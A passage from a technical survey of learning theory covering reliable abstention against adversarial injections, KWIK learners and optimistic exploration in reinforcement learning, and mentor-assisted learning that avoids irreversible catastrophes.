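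Thresholds show how the method defeats the bisecting adversary. Suppose clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the possible thresholds form an interval of length w. Two points are never shattered, so with β equal to a million the potential is 1 + 1,000,000·w. The learner abstains only when both labels would keep more than three quarters of the potential, which requires w to be below one millionth. Until then it always predicts, and each mistake at least halves the interval. After at most 22 mistakes, it abstains on every input in the interval. The adversary can go on bisecting, but these rounds no longer count against the learner, and a clean input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the interval.

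For larger d, knowing the distribution is a very strong assumption. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the 2023 learner compares probabilities as small as 10⁻⁶⁰. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating such probabilities straightforwardly would take T^(O(d)) samples.

### A clean block that the learner cannot find

A learner that does not know the distribution may have to make far more errors. Edelman and Goel proved that, for some class of VC dimension 1, the total number of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs must grow at least as fast as √T.

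The inputs in the example are the nodes of a tree. Each rule gives label 1 to the nodes on the path from the root to one node, and 0 to all others. The class cannot shatter any pair of nodes. If one lies above the other, no rule gives the lower one label 1 and the upper one label 0. If neither lies above the other, no path contains both, so no rule gives both label 1.

For a run of a million rounds, the adversary uses a part of the tree in which every node has 1,000 children and draws a random path down from the root. It divides the run into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. The inputs of the first block are random children of the root, and the inputs of each later block are random children of the next node on the path. In every block, exactly one of the 1,000 children lies on the path and has label 1. The adversary then chooses one block at random to be the clean one and injects the inputs of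 all the others. The learner sees the same inputs and labels no matter which block is clean.

Suppose a child appears for the first time and the block's child with label 1 has not appeared yet. If the learner predicts, it is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000. If it abstains, the abstention counts with probability 1/1,000, because one block in 1,000 is clean. Either way, its expected loss is at least 0.001, apart from a negligible exception when only one child is left. An average block has about 430 such rounds, so the learner loses about 430 over the whole run.

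If the learner knew the distribution, it would know which children appear in clean rounds, and the weighted potential would guarantee at most 48 mistakes and two expected clean abstentions. Thresholds also have VC dimension 1, but a learner needs only about 29 clean abstentions on them without knowing anything about the distribution. So the VC dimension alone does not determine the best rate when the distribution is unknown.

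### The cost of almost never being wrong

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, turned the lower bound into a trade-off between mistakes and clean abstentions. For some class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, every learner faces an adversary that forces at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected clean abstentions.

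So at α = 0, a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below 1/32 must abstain in at least half of all rounds in the worst case, and all of these abstentions count.

A single block of the tree example shows the effect. Suppose the root has four million children, and one of them, chosen at random, has label 1. Each of a million clean inputs is a random child. On average, about 787,000 of these inputs are new children that appear before the one with label 1. A prediction on such an input is wrong with probability at least one in four million, so a learner that makes at most 1/32 mistakes in expectation can predict on at most 125,000 of them on average. It must abstain on the remaining 662,000 or more.

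A learner that answered 0 until its first mistake would never abstain, and would make one mistake with probability 22% and otherwise none. This example contains no injected inputs, and knowing the distribution would not help, because the difficulty is the same as for the lamp with one special switch setting.

### Predicting when a mistake would teach a lot

When the learner doesn't know which inputs are typical, it needs a rule for when to risk a prediction. Goel and colleagues found one for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Their learners predict on an uncertain input only if a mistake would settle many earlier inputs.

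For example, suppose a plant survives only if each of p conditions, such as temperature and humidity, lies in a certain range. The learner keeps the smallest box that contains all the inputs with label 1. When an uncertain new input lies outside the box, the learner counts the earlier inputs that fall between the box and the new input in at least one coordinate. If it counts at least m, it predicts 0, and otherwise it abstains. If the prediction is wrong, the box grows past each of these inputs in at least one coordinate. The box can grow past each input at most once per coordinate, so the learner makes at most pT/m mistakes.

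The learner abstains on a clean input only if few other inputs lie between it and the box. Whatever the adversary injects, at most 2(m + p) of the clean inputs so far can be in this position, so by the random-order argument there are at most about 2(m + p)·ln T clean abstentions. The best m makes both numbers of order √(pT·log T). For VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues obtain order √(T·log T), which matches the later lower bound up to the logarithmic factor.

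Edelman and Goel generalised the method. Their learner looks for *witnesses*, which are small sets of earlier inputs that help determine the label of another input. It predicts only if a mistake would remove much of the uncertainty about these sets. Edelman and Goel use two measures to show which classes have enough witnesses.

The first is the *inference dimension*, which comes from active learning. It applies to rules that give each input a score and label it by the sign of the score. It is the smallest k such that, for any rule and any k inputs, at least one input's label follows from the labels of the other k − 1 and the order of their scores. A finite inference dimension k gives a total error of order T^(1−1/k), up to logarithms. For half-planes, k is 5 and this becomes T^(4/5).

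The second measure, the *certificate dimension*, has a weaker requirement. Every large enough set of labelled inputs must contain k inputs such that one clue about k − 1 of them, together with all the other labels in the set, determines the label of the last. The clue can take only a limited number of values. For half-planes, a clue about two points is enough, and it has three possible values: the first point lies farther towards the side with label 1, the second does, or they are level. This gives k = 3 and a rate of T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(4/5) is about 63,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

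In the offline setting, an attacker adds correctly labelled training data to cause an error on one chosen test point. Half-planes are not robustly learnable under this attack. Edelman and Goel explain that the attack does little damage in the online model, because the attacker may need many injected inputs to spoil one clean round, and the learner is not penalized for abstaining on those inputs or labelling them correctly.

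### Every class of finite VC dimension

Half-spaces in three or more dimensions have infinite inference dimension, so Edelman and Goel's method does not cover them. Yu and Blanchard found the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. It runs many learners in parallel, each treating a different set of past rounds as a clean sample. At least one of these sets is clean, and a boosting procedure combines the learners into one that does nearly as well as the one with the clean set. For α up to 1/3, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) clean abstentions, up to logarithmic factors. At α = 1/4, both grow like T^(3/4). These bounds assume the adversary fixes its injections in advance.

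Goel and colleagues had suggested estimating ρₖ from the history. Call a set of earlier inputs *free* if the rules that fit the labels of all the other earlier inputs can label the set in every possible way. With purely random inputs, the share of k-input sets that are free is a good estimate of ρₖ. The adversary can ruin this estimate by repeating one input many times. The other copies fix each copy's label, so no copy is free and the share of free inputs falls towards zero, although the learner has gained no information. Blanchard and colleagues replaced the guessing with a direct count, which adds up the free sets without dividing by the number of all sets. A free set of k inputs contributes βᵏ, where β is now at most 1/4, and the empty set contributes 1.

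A new input multiplies this sum by at most 1 + β. The learner uses the same three-quarters rule as before, so each mistake cuts the sum to at most three quarters of its value. Since the sum never falls below 1, the learner makes at most about 3.5·βT mistakes.

The bound on abstentions relies on the sum not depending on the order of the inputs. If the adversary fixed its injections in advance, we can treat them as all coming first, followed by the clean inputs in random order. We call an input bad if the learner would abstain on it if it arrived last. Blanchard and colleagues use the fact that a free set has at most d members to show that at most about 2d/β inputs in any history are bad. The i-th clean input is therefore bad with probability at most about 2d/(βi), and summing over i gives at most about (2d/β)·ln T expected abstentions on clean inputs. Giving older inputs more weight removes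 the logarithm.

This gives on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) expected clean abstentions for any α in [0, 1). Setting β = √(d/T) makes both of order √(dT).

Blanchard and colleagues also proved that this trade-off is the best possible up to constant factors. Their proof uses d copies of the tree example that share one hidden clean block. For any A between 1 and T/32, a learner with at most A expected clean abstentions has at least min(dT/A, T)/1,024 expected mistakes in the worst case. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For d = 10 and a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200. The theorem's upper bound on mistakes at β = √(d/T) is 21,500, while the lower bound on the sum of mistakes and clean abstentions is about 3.

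The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Clean distribution | Classes | Injections | Mistakes | Clean abstentions | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | VC dimension d | may react | d² | d | Goel and colleagues |
| known | VC dimension d | may react | d | at most 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
| unknown | VC dimension 1 | may react | √T | √T | Goel and colleagues |
| unknown | half-planes | may react | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
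| unknown | VC dimension d | fixed in advance | T^(3/4) | d²·T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
| unknown | VC dimension d | fixed in advance | √(dT) | √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |

### Adversaries that react, hidden labels and noise

The random-order argument fails for the general algorithms if the adversary reacts to the clean inputs, because a different order of clean inputs would have led to different injections. Yu and Blanchard therefore require a finite *reduction dimension*. Fixing the labels of a limited number of inputs restricts H to a smaller class, which depends on the labels chosen. The reduction dimension is finite if the number of these classes that differ on n given inputs grows only as a power of n.

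For linear classifiers in p dimensions, which meet this condition, Blanchard and colleagues prove bounds of order T^α + p⁵·log⁵T on mistakes and p⁵·T^(1−α)·log⁵T on clean abstentions. The growth with T is nearly optimal, but the other factors are very large. For half-planes and a million rounds, p⁵·ln⁵T is about 16 million, more than the number of rounds, so the bounds guarantee nothing. It is not known whether a learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension against an adversary that reacts. The general algorithms are also slow, since computing the potentials typically takes time exponential in d.

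The learner does not always need to see the label after abstaining. If it knows the distribution, the weighted potential works without those labels, because the learner updates the version space only after mistakes. If it does not know the distribution, it cannot simply store the labels it sees. It sees labels only in rounds where it chose to predict, and the random-order argument does not apply to rounds selected this way. The algorithm of Blanchard and colleagues instead keeps all inputs without labels, uses a label only after a mistake, and resets the version space at regular intervals. When the injections are fixed in advance, this adds on the order of d·log³T clean abstentions.

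All these results require every label to follow the target exactly. Heinzler's ETH Zürich thesis studies random classification noise, in which some labels are flipped by chance, so the learner must decide when it has enough evidence to shrink the version space. Heinzler constructs a learner for thresholds that abstains in the disagreement region and proves bounds on its expected mistakes and clean abstentions. The thesis also explores learners that use shattering probabilities to handle noisy labels, and describes the obstacles to extending the 2023 method to this setting.

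## KWIK learners inside reinforcement learning

Li, Littman and Walsh designed KWIK for reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions help determine its inputs. Their aim was efficient exploration, not safety. Agents built on KWIK learners deliberately try actions whose effects they cannot yet predict.

The usual model of the environment is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s, receives a reward with mean R(s, a), and moves to a random next state with probabilities T(s, a). The agent does not know R or T. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the expected total of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy has a value above V_max = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

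### Optimism about unknown actions

Exploring at random can take exponentially long. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) shows this with a row of states. Suppose the row has 20 states and every episode starts at the left end and lasts 20 steps. One action moves right, the other moves left, and only the rightmost state gives a reward, so the agent gets nothing unless it moves right 19 times in a row. An agent that starts with value estimates of zero and chooses actions at random needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 episodes on average to find the reward.

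Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, avoid this with a simple rule about ignorance:

1. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. A state-action pair becomes *known* after m visits.
2. For a known pair, the agent's model uses the average reward and the next-state frequencies from those visits. For an unknown pair, the model assumes the highest possible reward in that step and every later one.
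3. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it.

Nothing is random in the row of 20 states, so one visit makes a state-action pair known. There are 38 pairs, excluding those in the rightmost state. As in the navigation problem, every bad episode makes at least one more pair known, so the agent has at most 38 bad episodes.

### From visit counts to any KWIK learner

R-MAX learns about each pair separately, like the memorization algorithm. Li and colleagues generalised R-MAX in the 2011 journal version of their paper. Their agent has one KWIK learner for T and one for R. To plan, it queries both learners about every pair, and if either abstains, the agent plans as if the pair led to an imaginary state that gives the highest reward forever. When the agent visits such a pair, it passes the observed outcome to whichever learner abstained. R-MAX is the special case in which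 a separate die learner predicts the next state for each pair.

Planning requires accurate predictions for every state-action pair that the learners treat as known, including pairs that the agent never visits. The KWIK guarantee covers all of these pairs because the adversary could choose any of them as the next input.

Call a step poor if the agent's policy is worth more than ε less than the best policy from the same state. If the learners have KWIK bounds B_T and B_R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of poor steps is at most of order

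(V_max / (ε(1 − γ))) · (B_T + B_R) · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

The learners must be accurate to order ε(1 − γ)/V_max for the transition function T and ε(1 − γ) for the reward function R. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) call an algorithm *PAC-MDP* if it learns near-optimal behaviour from a polynomial number of samples, as R-MAX does.

The proof shows that a poor policy is likely to reach an unknown pair soon. If the learners' errors on known pairs are at most ε_R for rewards and ε_T for next-state probabilities (summed over all next states), those errors change the value of any policy by at most (ε_R + γ·ε_T·V_max)/(1 − γ). Suppose this bound is at most ε/4.

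- The model is optimistic about unknown pairs and nearly right about known ones, so it values the agent's policy at no less than the true optimum minus ε/4.
- If the policy is in fact more than ε below the optimum, the model overrates it by more than 3ε/4.
- Errors on known pairs account for at most ε/4 of this gap. Rewards more than H steps ahead account for at most another ε/4, if H is large enough that γ^H·V_max ≤ ε/4.
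- The rest, more than ε/4, must come from runs that reach an unknown pair within H steps. Such a run can account for at most V_max, so its probability is more than ε/(4V_max).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the agent has at least a 2.5% chance of reaching an unknown pair within 36 steps of any poor step. Until it reaches one, the model doesn't change, so neither does the policy. Each arrival uses one of at most B_T + B_R abstentions, so on average the agent takes at most 40 × 36 = 1,440 poor steps per available abstention.

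A polynomial bound can still be enormous. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the same γ and ε require an ε_T of about 0.0025. A die learner needs on the order of 16 million rolls of a 100-sided die to reach that accuracy, so the bound for R-MAX comes to about nine trillion poor steps, even with logarithmic factors left out. In practice people choose m by hand. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a variant named V-MAX, report that R-MAX still performs poorly because its early exploration in each state is random. It ignores the outcomes of the first m − 1 visits to each state-action pair, so all unknown actions look equally good.

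The theorem also bounds only the amount of experience the agent needs, not the computation. Finding the best policy for the model can take exponential time when a compact description, such as a list of switches, represents a huge number of states.

### Why a guess cannot replace ⊥

*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, gives the example of a combination lock with 20 switches. Like the lamp with one special setting, it has a mistake bound of 1. An agent that plans with the prediction "stays shut" has no reason to try any setting. It never observes the outcome that would correct the learner, so the one permitted mistake never occurs and the agent's policy stays poor forever. The mistake bound doesn't prevent this because it limits only errors on inputs the learner receives, and the wrong prediction keeps the agent from trying the setting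 that opens the lock.

A PAC learner instead fails because the agent changes the distribution of inputs whenever it changes its policy. Suppose a robot's model is right about 99.9% of the situations it has met, but wrongly predicts that a certain locked door will open. Because of this error, a planner looking for the shortest route may choose that door. The robot can collect new data and retrain, but the PAC guarantee does not limit how many times it must do so.

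A KWIK learner makes the agent try the lock, but, as with the lamp, it may have to try all 2²⁰ settings.

### An experiment with simulated stocks

Walsh and colleagues tested their KWIK linear regression in a simulated market with three sectors and two stocks per sector. A rising stock that the agent owns pays between 0.5 and 1.5, and a falling one costs between 0.5 and 1.5. The agent sees only the total reward, so it must work out the individual contributions by linear regression. They ran each of six learners 20 times for 250 steps, updating the models every five steps.

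| Reward learner | Treatment of unknown rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of Walsh and colleagues | all estimates start at 10 | among the two fastest |
| Regression of Walsh and colleagues | 6, the highest reward, after ⊥ | among the two fastest |
| Strehl and Littman's regression | 6 after ⊥ | slower |
| Table without generalisation | separate entry for every case | far slower |
| Ordinary regression | no exploration | slower |
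| Ordinary regression | occasional random actions | did not find the correct model |

All the differences were significant at the 95% level, except the one between the two versions of the paper's own algorithm. The regression without exploration eventually learned the model, so this market was less of a trap than the three-path navigation problem.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem. Both KWIK regressions used thresholds of 1 for abstaining. At that threshold, the theorem of Walsh and colleagues would guarantee their regression an accuracy no better than twice the length of the true weight vector, which is useless. The version that starts its estimates at 10 also updates them at every step. An agent can do this because it sees every reward, whereas under the KWIK protocol it wouldn't see the reward after a prediction.

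Regression can also estimate the separate probabilities of effects that sometimes look the same. In another test, the action "paint" leaves an object painted with probability 0.6, painted and scratched with probability 0.3, and unchanged with probability 0.1. If the object already has a scratch, the agent cannot distinguish the first two effects and can only estimate their combined probability, 0.9. Regression uses these observations together with those of unscratched objects to estimate each probability. Over 1,000 runs, it learned much faster than a learner that estimated the probabilities separately for each way in which the effects can look alike.

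### Learning values without a model

These agents learn how the environment works and then plan. Many practical systems instead estimate the value of each action directly. Wen and Van Roy note that Li and Littman reduced this problem to KWIK regression but did not show how to solve the general regression problem efficiently, and that it is unclear whether an efficient solution exists.

Their own algorithm, for environments without randomness, keeps a set of value functions that fit past experience and acts on the most optimistic of them. If the class of candidate functions contains the true value function, the number of episodes in which the algorithm acts suboptimally is at most the eluder dimension of the class. This is a strong result for linear functions, but the eluder dimension is exponentially large even for single ReLU units.

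### A teacher for what exploration cannot find

A single demonstration can reveal the lock's combination. In the framework that Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison presented in 2011, an agent works in episodes, and a teacher may demonstrate its own policy before each one.

An agent that uses only mistake-bound learners relies too much on its teacher. It stays within the part of the world the teacher has shown it, so the number of demonstrations can grow with the number of state-action pairs, even when the agent could have explored them alone. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison therefore use learners that may both abstain and make a limited number of mistakes, as in the model of Sayedi and colleagues, but with noisy labels. The agent explores optimistically where a learner abstains and uses the learner's predictions elsewhere. Demonstrations correct the errors that exploration would miss.

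Before each episode, the agent reports the value U that it expects to achieve. In the simplest version, the model's values are accurate to ε/2 once it has learned enough, and the teacher demonstrates only if U is more than ε/2 below the value of its own policy. There are two cases:

- If U is above this level but the agent does more than ε worse than the teacher, the agent has overestimated its own policy by more than ε/2. Its own experience will show the error, so the teacher does nothing.
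- If U is below this level, the agent's model must undervalue the teacher's policy, because the agent has picked the policy that its model rates highest. A demonstration will therefore probably correct the model.

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison prove that the number of demonstrations is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and the number of *pessimistic mistakes*, which are predictions that make some policy look worse than it is. Abstentions never lead to a demonstration, because the agent treats them optimistically.

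One experiment compared a KWIK agent, a mistake-bound agent and an agent that mixed the two approaches on a block-stacking task. Each action works only if three or four conditions hold, and it has a reliable version that succeeds 80% of the time and an unreliable one that succeeds 20% of the time. The agent must learn both the conditions and the probabilities. The KWIK agent never got a demonstration, because its expectations stayed high, and it spent exponentially long testing possible conditions. The mistake-bound agent learned the conditions from the first demonstration but needed several more to learn the probabilities. The mixed agent generally needed one demonstration and then learned the probabilities by itself, faster than the mistake-bound agent. It received extra demonstrations only twice in 30 trials.

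In a second test, the agent could hunt a monster or pick berries, and the teacher knew the best way to hunt but ignored the berries. The KWIK agent explored with little success. The mistake-bound agent learned to hunt but rarely found the berries. The mixed agent found the berries on its own, learned to hunt from the teacher, and overtook the mistake-bound agent between episodes 5 and 10.

### The same signal for a cautious agent

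Optimism about unknown actions makes sense only if trying them has little downside. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison explicitly assume this, since they judge the teacher's demonstrations to be far more burdensome than the agent's steps. Their teacher lets an overconfident agent learn from its own mistakes.

Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase has never tried rolling forward. R-MAX assigns the highest possible value to this action, so the robot may well take it. If someone carries the robot back up after each fall, it can keep falling until it has tried the action m times, because the outcomes don't change the model until then. If m is 185, as it was for the coin learner, the robot could fall 185 times.

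The theorem still holds if the first fall destroys the robot. It compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the current state, and a broken robot has no better policy, so by this measure the whole run contains only one poor step. This problem does not arise in experiments and theorems that divide learning into episodes, because every episode begins with a working agent.

A cautious agent can use the same KWIK learners and change only the reward its planner assigns when they return ⊥, from the highest possible to the lowest. Its policy is then worth at least as much as the model predicts, apart from small errors on known pairs. The optimistic agent has no such guarantee. But the cautious agent avoids unknown pairs whenever it can, so it never learns about them, as in the navigation problem. The KWIK bound still limits how often it abstains, but the proof that poor steps are rare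 no longer works because it depends on optimism. To improve, the agent needs labels it can get without acting, for example from a mentor.

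## Asking a mentor when actions cannot be undone

An agent with a mentor can learn whether an action is safe without trying it. Plaut and colleagues built a model of online learning on this idea. In each round the agent sees an input and either picks an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do and the agent copies it. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is therefore the product of its payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

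Suppose every round carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. The average payoff is 0.999999, but the chance of surviving a million rounds is about 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also go to zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient. The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was, so it learns only from the mentor.

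### Carrying an answer over to a similar input

In most real problems the same input never comes twice, so the agent needs to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If the agent responds to input x with the action the mentor would take on another input x′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action on x by at most L·‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant.

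For example, suppose a delivery robot meets slopes of different steepness and L is 0.001 per degree. If the mentor would cross an 8-degree slope, then crossing an 8.5-degree slope is at most 0.0005 riskier than whatever the mentor would do on that slope.

The assumption also limits how bad a mistake can be. Near the point where the mentor switches from one action to another, both actions must be almost equally safe. A shelf that holds every weight below 500 and collapses at 500 violates this for every L, if weights can be any real number. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) responds that distance depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the risk of cancer jumps for spots above 3 mm on an X-ray, a good encoding places spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, but it must be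 able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones. This moves much of the difficulty into the distance measure, because a measure that separates 3 mm from 3.1 mm already contains part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

Without local generalization, a mentor helps little even when the policies are simple. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the mentor takes action 1 in one short interval and action 0 elsewhere, and any deviation from the mentor is fatal. Such policies have VC dimension 2. If the agent sees a million random inputs and may ask about 1,000 of them, and the special interval is one of 32,000 equal sections, the agent has about a 3% chance of finding it. Otherwise it will almost certainly die, either by taking action 0 in the special section, which comes up about 30 times, or by taking action 1 in the wrong place. This is the problem of the lamp with one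 special switch setting, except that a wrong guess is fatal.

### Tiny risks that add up

Local generalization alone is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret of any algorithm goes to 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certainly does not. This holds even if the inputs are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

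The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin toss in each decides which of two actions is safe. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and worst in the middle, where its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f). The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

With a million rounds, L = 1, 1,000 questions and f = 31,623, the agent can settle at most 1,000 sections, and in the rest it is wrong half the time on average. An average mistake adds a risk of only 0.000008, but the risks from about 484,000 mistakes add up to 3.8, which leaves a survival chance of about 2%.

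The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds, T. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. If there were as many sections as rounds, the agent would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving even if it were always wrong.

### When the agent asks

To avoid this result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable online. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are *σ-smooth*. This means that the adversary picks a distribution for each input, but the distribution can't give any region more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution.

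The class may be infinite, so the agent first replaces it with a finite list of policies that approximates it. It keeps a weight for each policy on the list, as in exponential weights. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action this policy proposes.
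3. It measures the distance to the nearest stored input on which the mentor chose that same action. If the distance exceeds a threshold r, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it with the input.
4. If the distance is at most r, it takes the proposed action.

Suppose r is 1 degree, and the robot has stored the mentor's answers, which were to cross slopes of 5 and 8 degrees and to take a detour at 15. On a slope of 8.5 degrees, the robot crosses if the drawn policy proposes crossing. If the policy proposes a detour, the robot asks, because the nearest stored detour is 6.5 degrees away. At 11 degrees it asks either way.

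The weights limit how often the agent errs, and the distance check ensures that each error adds a risk of at most L·r. For one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and a class of Littlestone dimension 1, the settings are p = 10% and r = 0.0001. The expected number of errors is then at most about 3,000, so the expected regret is at most about 0.3·L.

The distance check causes only a limited number of questions. Some stored inputs may lie close together because the proposed action was wrong, but the bound on errors limits how many of these there are. The others that share a mentor action are more than r apart, and a region of diameter D in n dimensions can hold only about (D/r)ⁿ of them, up to a constant factor.

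### From a product to a sum

The survival chance is a product, but this argument adds up losses. The step is valid because payoffs are at most 1. Start with the product of the mentor's payoffs aₜ and replace them one at a time with the agent's payoffs bₜ. Each replacement lowers the product by at most aₜ − bₜ, so

a₁·a₂·…·a_T − b₁·b₂·…·b_T ≤ (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (a_T − b_T)

whenever every aₜ is at least bₜ. If the agent does better than the mentor in some round, the proof counts the two as equal. This is the union bound in another form, since the agent's extra risk over the whole run is at most the sum of its extra risks in the rounds. The inequality is useful only if the sum is well below 1. A sum that grows like √T, as in ordinary online learning, gives no guarantee of survival at all.

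### The rates

For two actions, inputs in n dimensions with diameter D, and a class of dimension d, Plaut and colleagues obtain

- regret of order (dL/σ)·T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T;
- a number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))·((d/σ)·log T + Dⁿ).

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the bounds do not depend on σ and hold even if an adversary chooses every input. In the smooth case, the proof gives a slightly higher power of the logarithm than appears in the theorem. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

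The 2025 paper tightens the limit on the number of errors. By the same reasoning as for VUE's random checks, a learner with a mistake bound of d makes at most d/p errors on average, which is 10 in the example above instead of 3,000. With the same p and r, the regret is at most 0.001·L. The paper's main theorem uses most of this gain to reduce the number of questions. The table gives the growth rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factors d, L, σ and D.

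| Dimensions n | Questions, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Regret, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks in more than half of all rounds and the regret bound is close to useless. At the 2025 rate, the share of rounds in which it asks would fall to 10% only after about 10²² rounds. The list of policies is also an obstacle, since in the smooth case with d = 10 and one-dimensional inputs, the 2024 algorithm may need about 10⁵⁶ policies for a run of a million rounds.

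The agent can do much better on some simple classes. For one-dimensional inputs and a mentor who switches actions only a few times along the line, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that asks the mentor once in each small interval and repeats the answer for other inputs in that interval. It splits an interval in two after many inputs have landed there. For thresholds between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a million rounds, it can keep regret to at most 0.04 with at most 50,000 questions, even if an adversary chooses every input. The bisecting adversary can still force mistakes by choosing inputs ever closer to the threshold, but local generalization makes both actions almost equally safe there. It is an open question whether a similar guarantee holds for every class of finite VC dimension.

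The agent has to know T in advance. Regret against a flawless mentor can only grow during a run, so a longer run can end with less regret only if the agent is more careful from the start. An agent that does not know T behaves the same way in its first thousand rounds whatever T is, and it cannot undo the risks it took then. The standard trick of restarting with a doubled horizon whenever the old one runs out does not remove this requirement, although the 2025 paper claims it does. Restarting can keep the total risk low, but it cannot make the risk vanish as T grows.

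### How this differs from KWIK

Unlike a KWIK learner, the agent with a mentor acts on familiar inputs even when it is unsure of the right answer. It expects to make errors and relies on each one doing little harm, so a catastrophe is unlikely but possible.

The agent is also measured against the mentor, whereas a KWIK learner is measured against the true function. If the mentor has a 5% chance of disaster over the run, the agent's chance can be as high as 5% plus its regret. In return, the class of policies can be infinite, which a KWIK bound for two labels never allows. But the number of questions has no fixed limit, unlike the number of times a KWIK learner can abstain.

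### Environments without resets

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and survival is the only goal. In a Markov decision process, the two can end up in different states, and the agent should also earn rewards. Plaut and colleagues (2025) illustrate the danger of irreversible actions with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent on its own cannot know which is which. R-MAX's optimism does not help, because both actions look equally promising.

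They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and subtracting the agent's total reward from the mentor's. An agent that ends up in Hell has a regret of T − 1. The measure used for R-MAX would count only one poor step for this agent, as it does for the robot that breaks in its first fall.

The 2024 paper had asked whether any algorithm could keep both regret and questions sublinear in such an environment when the agent gets only one attempt. The 2025 paper answers yes, with the mentor as the benchmark, through three reductions:

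1. *From full feedback to occasional questions.* Take any online learner that normally sees every label. Ask the mentor at random in k of T rounds on average, and show the learner only those rounds. Its regret bound for k rounds then grows by a factor of T/k.
2. *From occasional questions to avoiding catastrophe.* Follow this learner on familiar inputs and ask on unfamiliar ones. If the learner makes at most R errors on average and the distance threshold is r, the total extra risk is at most L·r·R.
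3. *From avoiding catastrophe to high reward.* Use the same algorithm without change. If its total extra risk is at most ρ for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, its regret in the decision process is at most (T + 1)·ρ.

The third step also requires similarity between transitions: copying the mentor's action from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same distribution over next states as the mentor's own action would. The proof treats the chance of landing in a given set of states as a payoff. The agent never uses payoffs to make decisions, so its guarantee holds for every such set at once. If the agent's total deviation from the mentor is at most ρ, its probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most ρ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this difference lowers the agent's expected reward by at most ρ per round.

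In the example with one dimension, Littlestone dimension 1 and L = 1, ρ is 0.001, so the agent earns at most about 1,010 less than the mentor over a million rounds. It asks about 120,000 questions. In general, the theorem gives regret of order

L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ),

and the number of questions grows with the same power of T. The term 1/σ drops out when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Plaut and colleagues believe this to be the first guarantee of sublinear regret for such environments with infinitely many states. Two earlier results with a mentor, both from 2019, needed finitely many states, so an agent could eventually ask about each one.

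The agent imitates the mentor and ignores rewards altogether, so it has no means of discovering a better policy.

### Bayesian agents that defer

An agent with beliefs about how the world works can use rewards to improve on its mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent of this kind. It starts with a countable set of world-models, one of which must be true, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models.

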